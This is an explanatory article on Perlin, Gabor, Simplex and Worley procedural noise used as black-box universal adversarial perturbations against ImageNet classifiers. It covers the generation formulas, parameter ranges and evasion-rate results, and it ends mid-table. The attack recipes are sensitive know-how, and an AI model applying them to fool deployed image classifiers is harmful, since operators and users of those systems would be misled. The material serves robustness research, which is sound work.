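# Perlin and Gabor noise as universal adversarial perturbations of image classifiers

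## What are procedural noise and universal adversarial perturbations?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed pattern of small pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel a large share of all images. Procedural noise is a texture that a computer generates from a short formula, a few parameters and a random seed. Film studios and game developers have used it for decades to draw textures such as marble and clouds. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), at Imperial College London, combined the two in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They added procedural textures to photographs and recorded how often well-known classifiers then gave a wrong label. With Perlin noise, the best-known texture of this kind, single patterns made every ordinarily trained network in the test mislabel at least 58% of images. The researchers needed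 no knowledge of the networks' internal workings.

### Classifiers, perturbations and the budget

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest probability is the classifier's prediction. In the main experiments on universal perturbations, the labels are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

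In one example, Co and colleagues give a classifier a photograph of a tabby cat. It assigns "tabby" a probability of 0.706 and "tiger cat" 0.221. After they add a faint procedural texture, "shower curtain" leads with 0.236, ahead of "tabby" (0.157), "quilt" (0.140) and "tiger cat" (0.122). The top prediction is now wrong, but its probability is low. The image would still count as correctly classified under the "top five" scoring common on ImageNet, which accepts the true label anywhere among the five highest. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, also found that the top probability was fairly low for most of the images they attacked with universal perturbations. In one image that they followed closely, it fell until it roughly equalled the second-highest probability.

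An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that alters the prediction while a person would still give the image its old label. To keep the change small, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest amount by which any pixel value may move. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each of the three colour channels. With ε = 16, the budget in most of the procedural-noise experiments, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. A value of 250 may rise only to 255, because the attacker has to clip the result back into the valid range. In mathematical notation this is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation $v$, that is, on its largest entry:

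$$\|v\|_\infty = \max_j |v_j| \le \varepsilon$$

The bound limits how much each value in an image can change, but not how many values can change. An image for Inception v3, one of the classifiers that Co and colleagues attacked, measures 299 by 299 pixels with three color values per pixel, for a total of 268,203 values. A perturbation within the bound can change every one of them by the full 16.

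Most early attacks were image-specific. The attacker takes one photograph, uses the network's gradients (how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel) to find a perturbation for that photograph, and starts from scratch for the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked instead whether one perturbation could serve for nearly all images. Writing $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier predicts for image $x$, they looked for a small $v$ such that

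$$\Pr_{x}\big(f(x+v)\neq f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

where the probability runs over natural images and $1-\delta$ is the success rate the attacker wants. Such patterns exist, and they are strong. With a budget of 10 out of 255, one pattern changed the predictions of the network ResNet-152 on 84.0% of 50,000 images, none of which had played any part in computing it. Once the pattern exists, attacking a new image takes a single addition. Work on finding such patterns continues: *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) starts from the same definition and searches for them with an evolutionary algorithm.

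### What the attacker knows and wants

The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) divides attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the architecture and the training data, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

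A black-box attacker learns about a model by querying it, which means submitting an image and seeing the output. Some services return the full list of probabilities, which the attacker can use to improve an attack step by step. Others return only the winning label, so the attacker can't tell whether a failed attempt came close. Queries may cost money, and a long run of similar ones may alert the operator, so attackers try to use few. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Once an attacker has found a universal pattern, they can apply it to new images without further queries, and drawing a procedural pattern at random requires no queries at all.

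In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "toaster" for a picture of a cat. The procedural-noise attacks of Co and colleagues are untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success.

An attacker who can't see inside a model can also compute a perturbation on a network they have access to and try it on the target. If it still works, researchers say that it transfers. The universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for the network VGG-19 changed more than 53% of predictions on each of five other networks. This approach assumes that the attacker has a comparable network, and usually comparable training images, so Co and colleagues call it a partial black-box setting. They use "restrictive black-box" for an attacker with neither, and proposed procedural noise for that case.

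### Three ways of counting success

Papers define the success rate of these attacks differently, and the differences are large enough to mislead readers. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be images with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$.

The evasion rate of a pattern $v$ is the share of images whose predicted label differs from the true one after the perturbation:

$$E(v)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,i: f(x_i+v)\neq y_i\,\}\big|$$

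The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whatever the true label:

$$F(v)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,i: f(x_i+v)\neq f(x_i)\,\}\big|$$

The input-specific evasion rate belongs to a whole set $S$ of patterns. It is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under at least one of them:

$$I(S)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,i: f(x_i+s)\neq y_i \text{ for some } s\in S\,\}\big|$$

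A hypothetical example has ten images and two patterns, A and B. Before either pattern is added, the classifier gets images 1 to 8 right and images 9 and 10 wrong.

| Images | No perturbation | With pattern A | With pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3, 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5, 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7, 8 | right | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | same wrong label | same wrong label |
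| 10 | wrong | another wrong label | same wrong label |

Under pattern A, the classifier is wrong on images 1 to 4, 9 and 10, an evasion rate of 60%. Image 9 was already misclassified and keeps the same label, so only five predictions change and the fooling ratio is 50%. Pattern B also has an evasion rate of 60%, but its fooling ratio is 40%. The classifier is wrong under at least one of the two patterns on every image except 7 and 8, so the input-specific evasion rate is 80%.

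Evasion rate and fooling ratio differ by at most the classifier's ordinary error rate (20% in the example). When the classifier got an image right to begin with, its original prediction is the true label, so the two conditions coincide. Only images it originally got wrong can count toward one measure and not the other. For example, a perturbation that changes nothing has a fooling ratio of zero but an evasion rate equal to the ordinary error rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and Khrulkov and Oseledets report fooling ratios, whereas Co and colleagues report evasion rates, so Co and colleagues' percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

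The input-specific rate needs more careful interpretation, because adding patterns to the set can raise it but never lower it. It suits an attacker who can keep trying patterns on the same image until one works, while the plain evasion rate suits one who must commit to a single pattern. For attacks on one image at a time, Co and colleagues also use a "success rate", which is the input-specific rate calculated without the images the classifier got wrong before any noise was added. In the example, that is six out of eight, or 75%.

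### Spatial frequency and the Fourier spectrum

Much of the argument over why these patterns work concerns how coarse or fine they are. Spatial frequency measures this. In an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size, vertical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels (two dark, two light) go through 224 / 4 = 56 cycles from one side to the other. Stripes that repeat every 32 pixels go through 7. The finest possible stripes alternate from one pixel to the next, which gives 112 cycles, the maximum frequency along one axis.

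Any image is a sum of smooth striped waves, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and offset. The two-dimensional Fourier transform finds these waves. Its result, the spectrum, is usually drawn as a picture in which each point stands for one wave and its brightness shows the wave's strength. The point's distance from the centre gives the wave's frequency, and its angle gives the direction. Smooth vertical stripes with 7 cycles across the image show up as two bright dots on the horizontal axis, 7 steps to the left and right of the centre, because every wave appears twice, as mirror images. In the spectrum of a photograph, most of the strength is near the centre and comes from broad areas of light and shade. Sharp edges and fine detail contribute the points further out.

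A pattern with sharp edges can look coarse and still contain high spatial frequencies. If the 32-pixel stripes were flat black and flat white instead of shading smoothly into each other, they would have an edge only every 16 pixels, but their spectrum would have further dots at 21, 35, 49 and so on up to 105 cycles, the first about a third as strong as the dot at 7. When Co and colleagues write about frequency, they mostly mean how closely spaced a pattern's edges are. Edge frequency is a better name for that quantity, since it can vary somewhat independently of which spatial frequencies are strongest.

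### From film textures to attacks

Ken Perlin developed Perlin noise in 1983, after working on the Disney film *Tron*, because he was dissatisfied with the machine-like look of computer images at the time. *An Image Synthesizer* (Perlin, 1985) presented it as part of a system for generating natural-looking surfaces from formulas, including clouds, fire and water. Perlin's own page about the work also lists marble and oil films. The technique was practical because the texture needs no source image, and Perlin notes in *In the beginning* that storing or transmitting it takes practically no bandwidth. It earned him an Academy Award for technical achievement in 1997. By 2010, when *A Survey of Procedural Noise Functions* appeared, such functions were widely used in applications from film rendering to interactive games. Perlin noise interpolates between random gradients on a grid. Gabor noise,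 introduced in 2009, scatters many copies of a small striped patch at random and gives the artist closer control over the spectrum than Perlin noise does.

Universal perturbations computed from a network's gradients have visible structure, with bands and curves that recur across the image. Co and colleagues thought they looked rather like procedural textures, which suggested that an attacker might skip the gradients and generate a similar pattern from a formula. They also guessed that a pattern full of edges and shapes should be harder to filter out than speckle, which a network's convolutional and pooling layers tend to smooth away.

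Khrulkov and Oseledets had already suggested a similar idea based on their work with white-box attacks. Their gradient-based patterns resembled published pictures of what most strongly activates an early, edge-detecting layer in the GoogLeNet network. They suggested that if all networks learn to detect edges, adding edge-like noise has a good chance of disrupting any network's prediction.

Visual similarity is weak evidence that procedural noise acts as a universal adversarial perturbation, since two patterns can look alike to a person and affect a network quite differently. Experiments settled the point, and a year later *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) reported that the look-alike patterns also act as universal perturbations, though it described the phenomenon as poorly understood. The main benefit to an attacker was a smaller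 search space. In the Perlin version of the attack, four numbers determine the character of the pattern, so the attacker searches over those instead of 268,203 separate pixel values.

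## How are the Perlin and Gabor patterns made?

A formula computes the pixels of both patterns from a small amount of randomness, in the gradients for Perlin noise and in the positions of the patches for Gabor noise. Co and colleagues chose Perlin noise to represent the lattice family of procedural noise and Gabor noise to represent the sparse convolution family. They left out a third family, explicit noise, because storing its precomputed textures takes a lot of memory.

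### Perlin noise

A grid covers the image, with cells $\lambda_x$ pixels wide and $\lambda_y$ pixels high. The pixel in column $x$ and row $y$ has grid coordinates $x/\lambda_x$ and $y/\lambda_y$. Their whole-number parts identify the cell, and their fractional parts $(u,v)$ give the pixel's position inside it.

Every grid point has a pseudo-random gradient, a vector of length 1 that gives the direction in which the noise rises at that point. The program doesn't store a vector for each point. It keeps a shuffled list of integers, $Q$, and a list of vectors, $V$, and looks up the gradient of grid point $(i,j)$ as

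$$g_{ij} = V\big[\,Q[\,Q[i]+j\,]\,\big]$$

The same two lists always return the same gradient at the same point, so a seed that fixes the lists fixes the whole pattern.

To find the value at a pixel, the program takes each corner of its cell in turn and computes the dot product of the corner's gradient with the offset from the corner to the pixel. Geometrically, this is the height at that pixel of a tilted plane that passes through zero at the corner. The four planes usually give four different heights, $d_{00}$, $d_{10}$, $d_{01}$ and $d_{11}$, and the program blends them. The weights come from a fade curve,

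$$s(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$$

which rises from 0 at $t=0$ to 1 at $t=1$ and is flat at both ends. The noise value is

$$p = (1-s(v))\big[(1-s(u))\,d_{00} + s(u)\,d_{10}\big] + s(v)\big[(1-s(u))\,d_{01} + s(u)\,d_{11}\big]$$

Perlin's original version used the curve $3t^2-2t^3$, which is also flat at both ends, but its second derivative, $6-12t$, jumps from −6 to 6 wherever one cell meets the next. Perlin explains in *Implementing Improved Perlin Noise* (2004) that this jump showed up as grid-like marks when the noise controlled the bumps on a lit surface. In *Improving noise* (2002), Perlin replaced the original with the fifth-degree curve, whose second derivative is zero at both ends. Co and colleagues use this newer curve.

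As an example, take a pixel at position (0.25, 0.5) in a cell with these gradients:

| Corner | Gradient | Offset to the pixel | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.75, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.25, −0.5) | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (−0.75, −0.5) | 0.5 |

The fade curve gives $s(0.25) \approx 0.104$ and $s(0.5) = 0.5$. Blending the values at the first two corners gives 0.25 + 0.104 × 0.25 ≈ 0.276, and blending the other two gives −0.25 + 0.104 × 0.75 ≈ −0.172. The pixel is halfway between these two edges of the cell, so its value is the average of the two results, $p \approx 0.052$.

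On its own, Perlin noise looks like soft hills and valleys of roughly the same size. Perlin designed it to have most of its strength near one spatial frequency, so it resembles random speckle blurred until the fine detail is gone.

### Octaves and the sine colour map

Artists add detail by stacking several layers of noise, called octaves, each on a grid twice as fine as the one before. With $\Omega$ octaves, the sum is

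$$S(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\!\left(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\ \frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right)$$

Suppose the example pixel is in the first cell of the grid. In the second octave, its coordinates double to (0.5, 1), on the border between two smaller cells. In the third and fourth octaves, they are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are grid points. The noise is always zero at grid points, so these two octaves add nothing at this pixel.

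This formula gives all the layers equal strength. Perlin's "turbulence" function for wrinkled textures instead divides each layer by its frequency, so the fourth layer contributes only an eighth as much as the first. Equal weights make the fine layers more prominent. They also make the slopes steeper, which matters for the next step.

Smooth noise has few edges. To create some, Co and colleagues pass the sum through a sine:

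$$G(x,y) = \sin\big(2\pi\,\phi\,S(x,y)\big)$$

This is called a sine colour map, and $\phi$ is its frequency. The bands are like contour lines on a map, with the noise value as the height of the land. The shade goes from light to dark and back each time the height changes by $1/\phi$, so the bands are close together where the land is steep and far apart where it is nearly flat.

With a single octave, the example pixel has $S = p \approx 0.052$. At $\phi = 4$ the colour map turns this into $\sin(2\pi \times 0.207) \approx 0.96$, close to the brightest possible value. At $\phi = 36$ the same noise value takes the sine through 1.86 cycles, and the result is about −0.76, which is fairly dark.

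With the four gradients above, the noise along the row of pixels through the middle of this cell simplifies to $s(u)/2$, so it climbs from 0 at one side of the cell to 0.5 at the other. This climb produces two light-dark cycles at $\phi = 4$ and 18 at $\phi = 36$. If the cell is 112 pixels wide, half the width of a 224-pixel image, a cycle takes 56 pixels on average at $\phi = 4$ and about 6 at $\phi = 36$. The noise climbs fastest in the middle of the cell, where the finer bands repeat about every 3.3 pixels. The $\phi = 4$ pattern would look like broad, soft swells, and the $\phi = 36$ pattern like wood grain or fingerprint ridges.

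Perlin's earlier recipe for marble in graphics also uses a sine, but applies it to the horizontal position plus some noise, which produces roughly parallel veins that the noise bends. Co and colleagues apply the sine to the noise alone, so their bands have no built-in direction and close into loops around the noise's hills and valleys. An attacker can still stretch the pattern by choosing different values for $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$.

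When $\phi$ is very large, the pixel grid is too coarse to show the pattern accurately. At $\phi = 112$, the row above would need 56 cycles in 112 pixels, an average of two pixels per cycle, which is the finest an image can hold. The middle of the cell would need still finer bands, so the sampled pattern there breaks up into speckle or false, coarser bands. Perlin advises texture designers to avoid frequencies this high because of the speckling. Co and colleagues nevertheless let $\phi$ range up to the side length of the image, so some of their random patterns partly consist of speckle or false bands.

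### Gabor noise

The building block of Gabor noise is the Gabor kernel, a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. It is the product of a Gaussian (a round, bell-shaped bump) and a cosine wave:

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,(x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the bump in pixels, $\lambda$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring bright stripes, and $\omega$ is the direction perpendicular to the stripes. With $\sigma = 4$ and $\lambda = 6$, the kernel is 1 at its centre. Along $\omega$, it falls to −0.75 at 3 pixels from the centre, rises to 0.32 at 6 and is almost zero at 12. It looks like a bright bar between two dark ones, with a faint bright bar beyond each dark one.

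The two papers write the kernel's wave differently, which changes the meaning of $\lambda$. In their 2019 workshop paper on Gabor noise, Co and colleagues write the wave as $\cos[2\pi\lambda(\dots)]$ and call $\lambda$ a frequency, so a larger $\lambda$ would mean finer stripes. But they later say that $\lambda$ corresponds to the width of the bands, so a larger $\lambda$ would mean wider stripes. The 2018 paper uses $2\pi/\lambda$ and calls $\lambda$ a period. Both papers write the bump as $e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}$ and call $\sigma$ its width, although a larger $\sigma$ makes this bump narrower.

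According to the 2018 paper, its kernel comes from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. A copy of the relevant code, Mbed's *gabor.cpp Source File*, divides by $\lambda$ inside the cosine and by $2\sigma^2$ inside the exponential, as in the formula above. The documentation for OpenCvSharp, a version of the library for another programming language, describes $\lambda$ as the wavelength and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the Gaussian.

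The 2019 paper draws both $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ from the range 1.5 to 9, which supports the same reading. If $\lambda$ were a frequency in cycles per pixel, a value of 2 would make the cosine equal to 1 at every pixel along an axis, and there would be no stripes. With the printed form of the bump, even the smallest $\sigma$ would shrink the kernel to less than a thousandth of its central value one pixel away, leaving a dot. However, the paper also reports a weaker effect for $\lambda$ below 0.3, which is outside its own range and would make more sense as a frequency.

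To make a full texture, the program scatters points at random over the image, centres a copy of the kernel on each and adds the copies together. In the general form of Gabor noise, every point can have its own stripe spacing, direction and weight, which gives an artist a lot of freedom but adds many parameters. Co and colleagues use the same settings at every point, so only the positions are random. They also fix the size of the kernel, which is 23 pixels across in the 2019 paper, and use enough points to cover the whole image.

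A fourth parameter, the isotropy $\xi$, controls how many directions the stripes take:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{1}{\xi}\sum_{n=1}^{\xi}\sum_i g\!\left(x-x_i,\,y-y_i;\ \sigma,\lambda,\,\omega+\tfrac{n\pi}{\xi}\right)$$

With $\xi = 1$, all stripes run in the same direction, as in the 2019 paper. With $\xi = 2$, two sets of stripes run at right angles, and with $\xi = 12$, the sets are 15 degrees apart, so no direction stands out.

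At this point the contrast is uneven. The stripes of neighbouring patches reinforce one another where they line up, and cancel to grey where a bright stripe overlaps a dark one. In *Understanding and controlling contrast oscillations in stochastic texture algorithms*, Neyret and Heitz (2016) analysed this flaw in a class of texture methods that includes Perlin and Gabor noise, and showed how to control it. Co and colleagues apply Neyret and Heitz's algorithm to the Gabor patterns and call this step normalising the variance spectrum.

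The principle is easiest to see in a simplified version, which divides the noise at each pixel by the standard deviation of the noise around it. If the stripes swing between −1 and 1 in one part of the image and between −0.2 and 0.2 in another, their local standard deviations are about 0.71 and 0.14. After the division, both sets swing between about −1.4 and 1.4. The pattern now reaches full contrast everywhere, and faint stripes that would have been lost become edges.

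Normalisation therefore plays roughly the same role for Gabor noise as the sine colour map does for Perlin noise. When Co and colleagues swapped the two, the sine colour map obscured the striped patches of the Gabor noise, and normalising the Perlin noise produced flat images with few edges and no distinct pattern.

### Simplex and Worley noise

*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2021) added two more textures from computer graphics. One is Simplex noise, Perlin's successor to Perlin noise, which in two dimensions uses triangles instead of square cells. The program skews the coordinates so that it can find the triangle containing a pixel with simple arithmetic, looks up a pseudo-random gradient for each of the three corners, and undoes the skew. Each corner then contributes $\max(0,\,r^2-d^2)^4$ times the dot product of its gradient and the offset,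 where $d$ is the distance from the corner to the pixel and $r^2$ is usually 0.5 or 0.6. The program adds the three contributions without a fade curve. The main setting is a step $S$, 40 pixels in the published examples, which acts as the wavelength. Yan and colleagues also use three- and four-dimensional versions of the noise. Their algorithm has no octaves and no sine colour map. They chose Simplex noise because it takes less computation and lacks the directional streaks of Perlin noise, and they suspected that such rendering flaws might weaken an attack. That is a guess, since flaws that matter in graphics don't necessarily make a pattern less effective against a classifier.

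Worley noise uses distances instead of gradients. The program scatters points at random and shades each pixel according to its distance from the nearest one. This divides the image into irregular cells, one around each point, with sharp creases between them like those in cracked mud. The number of points sets the size of the cells. The published examples use 50 and 100 points, which would make the cells about 32 and 22 pixels across in a 224-pixel image. In the algorithm published by Yan and colleagues, the cells are grey and the points themselves are bright red.

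### From a texture to a perturbation

The sine colour map gives a Perlin pattern values between −1 and 1. Multiplying these by the budget ε = 16 gives the changes in pixel values. The example pixel would change by about +15 at $\phi = 4$ and −12 at $\phi = 36$. The formula gives one number per pixel, and adding it to all three colour channels produces a grey pattern.

The sine colour map also makes the pattern use more of its budget. The example pixel's raw noise value was only 0.052. Without the sine, this pixel would change by one or two levels, even if the attacker scaled the noise until its highest peak reached 16. A pattern with a few high peaks and values near zero elsewhere leaves most of the budget unused.

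Co and colleagues describe clipping as the last step. They limit the perturbation's values to between −16 and 16, add the result to the image, and clip again to the valid range from 0 to 255. The effect of the first clip depends on how strong the pattern is beforehand. If the attacker has multiplied the sine pattern by 16, the clip changes nothing. If they have multiplied it by 64, every sine value above 0.25 or below −0.25 hits the limit, which is about 84% of the pixels for evenly spaced bands. The soft bands become nearly flat stripes with hard edges, which add higher spatial frequencies to the spectrum. Two patterns with the same parameters and budget can therefore differ in both strength and spectrum because of this step alone.

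These are the parameters that the attacker can change in the 2018 paper:

| Noise | Parameter | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin | $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_y$ | width and height of a grid cell | above 0, up to the image's side length |
| Perlin | $\Omega$ | number of octaves | 1 to 4 |
| Perlin | $\phi$ | light-dark cycles per unit of noise value | above 0, up to the image's side length |
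| Gabor | $\sigma$ | width of the striped patch | above 0, up to the image's side length |
| Gabor | $\lambda$ | distance between stripes | above 0, up to the image's side length |
| Gabor | $\omega$ | direction | 0 to $2\pi$ |
| Gabor | $\xi$ | number of directions | 1 to 12 |

Co and colleagues stopped at 4 octaves and 12 directions because higher values made a negligible difference to the image. The 2019 paper fixes $\xi$ at 1, which leaves three parameters, and draws $\omega$ from 0 to $\pi$, since rotating stripes by half a turn doesn't change them. Its much narrower range for $\lambda$ also produces different textures. At a wavelength of 100 pixels, a patch 23 pixels wide would contain less than a quarter of a cycle and would be a plain blob.

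An attacker who tried ten values for each of $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_y$ and $\phi$, and all four values of $\Omega$, would have 4,000 Perlin patterns to test. Setting each of the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image separately to either −16 or 16 would allow $2^{268{,}203}$ patterns, almost all of them speckle. The Perlin formula excludes speckle by correlating each pixel with its neighbours, so its few parameters control features of the whole image, such as the spacing and direction of the bands. The seed sets the exact position of the bands, and the attacker can choose it at random.

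However, the attacker can't find a perturbation that the formula doesn't produce, no matter how well it might work. Co and colleagues suggest that more parameters, such as a choice of colour maps, would widen the range of patterns, but they warn that this may lower the high success rate of patterns drawn at random.

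## How many images does a randomly drawn pattern fool?

With the median random Perlin pattern at ε = 16, the classifier Inception v3 mislabeled 57.7% of images. It mislabeled 22.3% of the same images without any pattern, so the median pattern fools it on at least 45.6% of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

### The main experiment

These numbers come from the final version of the paper by Co and colleagues, published at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in November 2019. The team drew 1,000 Perlin patterns and 1,000 Gabor patterns, choosing their parameters at random from the full ranges, and tested each pattern on the same 5,000 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Four of the networks had ordinary training: VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2. A fifth had extra training against gradient-based attacks.

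Almost any noise lowers a classifier's accuracy somewhat, so the experiment needs a baseline. For theirs, Co and colleagues randomly moved every colour value of every pixel up or down by 16, the largest change allowed. A Perlin pattern with evenly spaced bands that shade smoothly from −16 to 16 makes smaller changes overall, with a root-mean-square of about 11. If it still fools the classifier on more images, the cause must be how the changes are arranged, not their size.

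The results on Inception v3 were as follows (all in %):

| Pattern | Median evasion rate | Highest evasion rate | Correctly classified images fooled, median | Correctly classified images fooled, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin | 57.7 | 73.2 | at least 45.6 | at least 65.5 |
| Gabor | 49.1 | 61.8 | at least 34.5 | at least 50.8 |
| Random ±16 | 27.0 | 27.9 | at least 6.0 | at least 7.2 |

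Random noise fools the classifier at nearly the same rate from one draw to the next. Co and colleagues tried 10,000 such patterns, and the highest rate was less than one percentage point above the median. Among the Perlin patterns, the gap between the median and the highest is 15.5 points, so the attacker's success depends more on which one they draw. The highest rates are slightly inflated, because the best result among 1,000 patterns on one set of images is partly due to luck. With 5,000 images, though, the margin of error on any single rate is only about 1.4 points either way.

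### Correcting for mistakes the network makes anyway

The last two columns of the table are a correction for clean error, the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Write $e$ for the clean error, $E$ for the evasion rate and $q$ for the share of correctly classified images that the pattern fools. The images that are wrong under the pattern can include, at most, all the old mistakes plus the newly fooled images:

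$$E \le e + (1-e)\,q \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q \ge \frac{E-e}{1-e}$$

For the median Perlin pattern, this gives (57.7 − 22.3) / 77.7, or 45.6%. The result is a minimum because noise sometimes corrects a wrong prediction. If it corrected one in ten of the original errors, the true figure would be 48.4%.

The correction matters most for weak attacks. Nearly all of random noise's 27.0% evasion rate is clean error. Before the correction, that rate is almost half the rate for Perlin noise, but afterward the median Perlin pattern's rate is more than seven times that of random noise.

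Correcting for clean error also changes the reading of an experiment by Yan and colleagues, who measured evasion rates at a budget of about 12 out of 255. They used three gradient methods to compute image-specific perturbations on Inception v3, then tested the altered images on VGG-19. One standard method, projected gradient descent, reached an evasion rate of 29.2%. VGG-19's clean error in Co and colleagues' sample was 29.4%, so those perturbations apparently had no effect on VGG-19. The best of the three methods reached 40.0%, and a Simplex pattern reached 61.2%. Assuming the same clean error, the corrected rates are 15% and 45%, so the procedural pattern's rate is about three times that of the best gradient method, instead of one and a half times. The corrected rates are approximate because the two groups used different samples of images.

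### The 98.3% figure and the other networks

Co and colleagues write in their introduction that the attacks can fool classifiers on up to 98.3% of inputs. This is the most quoted number from the main experiment, and it is higher than any in the table. It is an input-specific evasion rate for all 1,000 Perlin patterns on VGG-19, which already misclassified 29.4% of the images without the noise.

Correcting for clean error lowers the 98.3% figure only to 97.6%, because so few images were still classified correctly under all 1,000 patterns. The figure mainly reflects the number of attempts, up to 1,000 on each photograph.

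Co and colleagues report the same kind of result for Inception v3, but count only images the model originally classified correctly. Within 1,000 attempts, random Perlin patterns fooled 91.6% of these images and Gabor patterns fooled 86.1%. Including the images the model already misclassified gives input-specific evasion rates of about 93% and 89%.

The abstract also gives a figure for single patterns, "up to 90% of the dataset". The same sentence mentions Inception v3, but the best random Perlin pattern reached only 73.2% on that network, so the 90% must come from a more sensitive model. A safer guide is 58%, which Perlin patterns reached or exceeded on every network with ordinary training. Even after allowing for VGG-19's clean error, the highest of the four, that rate means a single pattern fooled at least 40% of the correctly classified images.

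The top-five scoring common on ImageNet makes a stricter test. These are the input-specific rates under that rule, in %:

| Network | No perturbation | Random ±16 | Gabor | Perlin | Perlin, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 9.5 | 28.0 | 90.2 | 92.6 | at least 91.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 29.5 | 82.5 | 85.3 | at least 84.0 |
| Inception v3 | 6.3 | 18.0 | 66.9 | 79.5 | at least 78.1 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 56.3 | 66.4 | at least 64.8 |

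For most images, at least one Perlin pattern pushed the true label out of the top five, even on Inception ResNet v2. The networks also differ much more by this measure than under the ordinary rule, where the rates on the weaker networks are all close to 100%.

### What changed after the preprint

In the 2018 preprint, Co and colleagues drew only 100 patterns of each kind and tested them on Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 and two adversarially trained versions of the latter. The five best Perlin patterns had evasion rates of 54.5% to 58.2% on Inception v3 and 45.6% to 48.6% on Inception ResNet v2. Single patterns fooled both networks more often in the published experiment.

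Drawing ten times as many patterns would by itself raise the maximum, but the parameter ranges changed too. Co and colleagues had originally looked at sample images and chosen settings that gave visible edges and curves, with the frequency $\phi$ of the sine colour map between 6 and 32. Three of the five best patterns had $\phi$ close to 30, which suggests that the upper limit may have excluded some stronger ones.

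Gabor-type noise improved more than Perlin noise. In the preprint, it went through the same sine colour map as Perlin noise, and 100 patterns together fooled Inception v3 on at least 59% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 73% for Perlin noise. With normalised contrast instead of the colour map, and 1,000 patterns instead of 100, the figures rose to 86.1% for Gabor-type noise and 91.6% for Perlin noise. Some of the rise in both came from trying more patterns.

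The preprint's conclusion described the attack as comparable to fast white-box methods, citing an 80.0% error rate on Inception v3 against 69.6% for a one-step gradient attack. The comparison was uneven because the Perlin attack had up to 100 attempts at each image and the gradient attack had one. The best single Perlin pattern reached only 58.2%. The published conclusion drops the claim of parity and instead emphasises how many fewer queries the attack needs than earlier black-box attacks, a saving that had grown from 25-fold to more than 100-fold with tuned patterns.

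### Gabor noise at a smaller budget

The 2019 workshop paper by Co and colleagues covers Gabor noise alone, at ε = 12. They tried 1,000 random patterns on 5,000 validation images and counted how often the prediction changed. They call the result an evasion rate, but it is a fooling ratio. A quarter of the patterns fall below the first quartile in this table, and a quarter lie above the third (all in %):

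| Network | Gabor, first quartile | Gabor, median | Gabor, third quartile | Random ±12, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 49.3 | 55.5 | 61.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 25.8 |
| Inception v3 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 13.2 |

The 14-point difference between the 34.9% for Inception v3 and the 49.1% from the main experiment doesn't measure the effect of the smaller budget on Gabor noise, because only the 49.1% includes clean error. The ranges of the noise parameters also differ.

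The choice of stripes made little difference on Inception v3, where the percentage of predictions changed varied by only about 4 points across half of the patterns. The corresponding range on VGG-19 was 12 points. The ten most effective patterns against VGG-19 changed between 69.7% and 71.4% of its predictions.

Random noise changes more of ResNet-50's predictions than of VGG-19's, although VGG-19 is the more sensitive of the two to Gabor noise. Someone who tested the networks only with random noise would therefore have wrongly concluded that ResNet-50 was the more fragile one.

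Co and colleagues also measured the largest change in any label's probability for each image and averaged it over the dataset. With the median Gabor pattern, the average was 39.1 percentage points on VGG-19, 37.7 on ResNet-50 and 31.8 on Inception v3. With random noise, it was 13.9, 19.3 and 11.8. The shifts under the Gabor pattern are too large for the label changes to come only from near-ties between two labels. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 have similar averages with this pattern, although VGG-19 changes its label noticeably more often.

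### Other textures and later tests

Yan and colleagues tested Simplex and Worley noise on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, again at a budget of about 12. These are evasion rates for particular settings of each noise, in %, so they still include clean error:

| Network | Simplex (2D, 3D and 4D versions) | Worley, 50 points | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
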